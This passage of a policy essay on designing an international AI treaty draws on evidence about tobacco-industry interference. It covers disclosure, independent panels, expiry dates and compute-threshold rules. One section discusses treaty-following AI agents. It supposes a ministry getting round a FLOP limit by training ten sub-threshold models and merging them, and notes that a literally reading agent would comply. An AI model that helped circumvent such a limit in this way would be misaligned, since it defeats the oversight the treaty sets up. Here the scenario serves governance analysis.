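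Governments have mostly ignored the detailed recommendations. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, compared 24 of them with the rules in 155 countries and found that governments had put 16% into effect. Only eight countries had adopted more than half. Most of the compliance came from general rules on political donations and officials' interests that were unrelated to the treaty. The study probably missed some informal practices, because it relied on documents and few governments answered its questions.

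Countries that did act often restricted only their health ministries. Companies could still approach the finance ministry or send third parties to speak for them. Norway's finance ministry set tobacco taxes using the industry's information on smuggling, despite doubts about its accuracy. Of the rules that Fooks and colleagues found against accepting help with drafting, only four explicitly covered third parties and two covered other ministries.

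More recent evidence is mixed. Campaigners score governments on how well they resist the tobacco industry. STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate in 46 Countries* compares 90 countries' scores in 2023 and 2025, and finds that 46 got worse and 34 improved. STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) found lobbyist registers in only 14 of the 100 countries surveyed, but 18 had recently adopted new protections or begun to apply existing ones.

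These scores depend partly on who awards them. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in the index after its government repealed strict anti-smoking laws, according to Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index*. New Zealand's Cancer Society wrote the country's section of the index, RNZ (2025) reported. The minister responsible, Casey Costello, said the industry had no involvement in the government's policies. But independent researchers have also found weak compliance. Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, studied 17 Indian states that had adopted policies under Article 5.3 and judged its implementation "far from desired".

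The narrowest rule, which keeps industry representatives off national delegations to the tobacco treaty's meetings, may have worked best. *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dorotheo, 2015) found that most of the seven South-East Asian countries it covered did this. A government can easily obey the rule, and other governments can see whether it does.

An AI treaty could copy part of the tobacco treaty's limits on industry influence by barring developers' employees and shareholders from delegations and from the technical body. Copying the rest would be harder. Health officials can write a smoking ban without a cigarette company's help, but regulators can't test a new AI model unless its developer gives them access. The treaty could let developers give evidence in recorded hearings but exclude them from the meetings where officials make decisions. The technical body would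 have to pay its engineers well, and a long ban on hiring people from the industry would leave it with experts whose knowledge was out of date.

### Publishing the evidence and checking it

Publication helps outsiders notice favours, as it did with the successive drafts of the Basel rules. An AI treaty could require the technical body to publish each draft, the advice it received and its reasons for any change. A list of meetings alone would achieve much less. Fooks and colleagues found that most governments that disclosed contacts with tobacco companies gave only basic details, such as the date, topic and attendees. They thought that letting civil-society groups observe the meetings might work best, but few governments allowed this.

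Some evidence about AI would be dangerous to publish. A report explaining why a model could help someone make a biological weapon might itself help them. Training records also contain trade secrets. The technical body could show such material to a few outside reviewers bound to secrecy, but everyone else would then have to trust those reviewers. Birhane and colleagues point to independent audits as one way to resist capture, but auditors also need protection from capture, especially if developers choose and pay them.

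A second panel makes capture harder only if the two panels are independent. Suppose developers who want looser limits have a 20% chance of capturing any one panel. If two independent panels must agree before the threshold can rise, the chance that developers control both is 4%. That chance is much closer to 20% if the same companies fund the research of most experts on both panels. A second panel also makes it easier to block changes. If those who want to keep the limits have a 20% chance of capturing each panel, the chance that they control at least one is 36%.

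Reviewers could be allowed to send a decision back with questions but not to block it permanently. That would reduce obstruction, but it would also let a determined technical body proceed despite their concerns.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes the parties reconsider a limit that may have outlived its purpose. It also gives countries without frontier AI another chance to demand what they were promised. Non-nuclear states lost that chance in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely. Most international agreements in Koremenos's random sample have a fixed duration, including over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

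The most important design choice is what happens if the parties cannot agree. In Finke's proposal, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties accept new conditions or agree to an extension. A country that wanted to escape the limits would therefore only have to refuse every proposal. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to lift them, a country that benefited from them could keep them by refusing. As a partial remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide whether to move to the next stage. Letting two-thirds of the members extend the treaty for two years at a time would also keep any single country from controlling the decision, though a country that lost the vote might leave.

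### Could AI systems enforce the treaty themselves?

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments use AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. These agents, which are AI systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, would otherwise obey the government that deployed them. Companies already train models to follow written principles, and the text of a treaty would serve a similar role under the proposal.

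If governments could deploy AI agents that reliably followed a treaty, this might ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. Inspectors could check that the agents complied, and might then need to see less of what they were doing. The agents could also keep applying the treaty after an election. But the proposal covers only agents that governments deploy, and leaves those of private companies for later work. Officials could also evade the treaty by giving a forbidden task to a person or to an agent not built to follow it. The article says that the legal, political and technical obstacles are still unsolved.

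Someone would also have to decide what the treaty means. Suppose it forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and a ministry tells its agent to train ten models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each and then merge them into one. Each run is legal if the agent reads the rule literally. An agent that considers the rule's purpose would probably refuse, since training the merged model would take nine times the permitted computation. Under the general law of treaties, readers must consider both the ordinary meaning of the words and the treaty's purpose, but lawyers who do so still disagree.

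The article considers having AI agents apply the general rules of treaty interpretation, or having the treaty set its own rules and create a tribunal to settle disputes. Under the first option, an agent's reading would depend heavily on how its developer had trained it, and the developer might be a company the treaty restrains. American and Chinese agents could learn to read the same clause in their own country's favour. The tribunal could give all agents the same reading, but a state that captured it could change every agent's behaviour with one ruling, whereas human officials might at least object or resign.

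It would help to publish the tribunal's rulings and to test each agent on disputed cases before a government could use it. Both sides would also need to confirm that the agent in use was the one they had tested. Those checks would again require the access to government computers that the proposal was supposed to reduce.

### Fixed rules or discretion?

A compute threshold written into the treaty gives companies little to lobby for between renegotiations, but it goes out of date as training methods improve. Letting a technical body change the threshold would keep it current, but companies and governments would then try to influence that body.

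Suppose the treaty's drafters expect training methods to become three times as efficient each year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, but the actual figure is four. The table shows the power of a training run at the legal limit after three years, relative to a value of 1 when the treaty began. In the table, a captured body is one that loosens the limit as far as the treaty allows.

| Rule for the threshold | Honest body | Captured body |
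|---|---|---|
| It never changes | 64 | 64 |
| It falls by two-thirds each year | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The body divides it by between 2.5 and 3.5 each year | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| The body divides it by between 2 and 4 each year | 1 | 8 |
| The body sets it freely | 1 | No upper limit |

The unchanging threshold can't be captured, but it is nearly useless by the third year. The automatic cut works much better and still gives no one discretion. Giving the body discretion within a narrow range improves the result if the body is honest and worsens it if companies have captured it. A wider range increases both effects.

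If the harm from a loose limit rose in proportion to these numbers, the wide range would be best when the chance of capture was below about 11%, the narrow range between 11% and 34%, and the automatic cut above 34%. Nobody could estimate the chance that precisely, and the danger might jump at some level of ability instead of rising smoothly. Still, the comparison suggests that a treaty should give its experts limited room to adjust the threshold.

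The automatic cut could also be too steep. If methods only doubled in efficiency each year, it would reduce the power of a legal training run to 30% of its original level after three years. Researchers would lose useful models for no gain in safety, and governments would have more reason to leave. Under the wide range, a body captured by developers who wanted to protect their older models could cut the power of a legal run even further, to an eighth.

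A treaty could also make the threshold easier to lower than to raise. The technical body might lower it alone for a limited time, as the Director-General could in an emergency under the MIRI draft, while raising it would require a council vote and an outside review. This makes sense if one oversized training run could do irreversible harm, while keeping a run too small would only cause delay. Critics who think the danger is exaggerated would object that the procedure keeps newcomers out. To answer them, the treaty could require the body to publish its evidence for the threshold every two years, with the threshold rising by a set amount if it did not. A captured body could then raise the threshold by missing the deadline, so the council would need the power to publish the evidence in its place.
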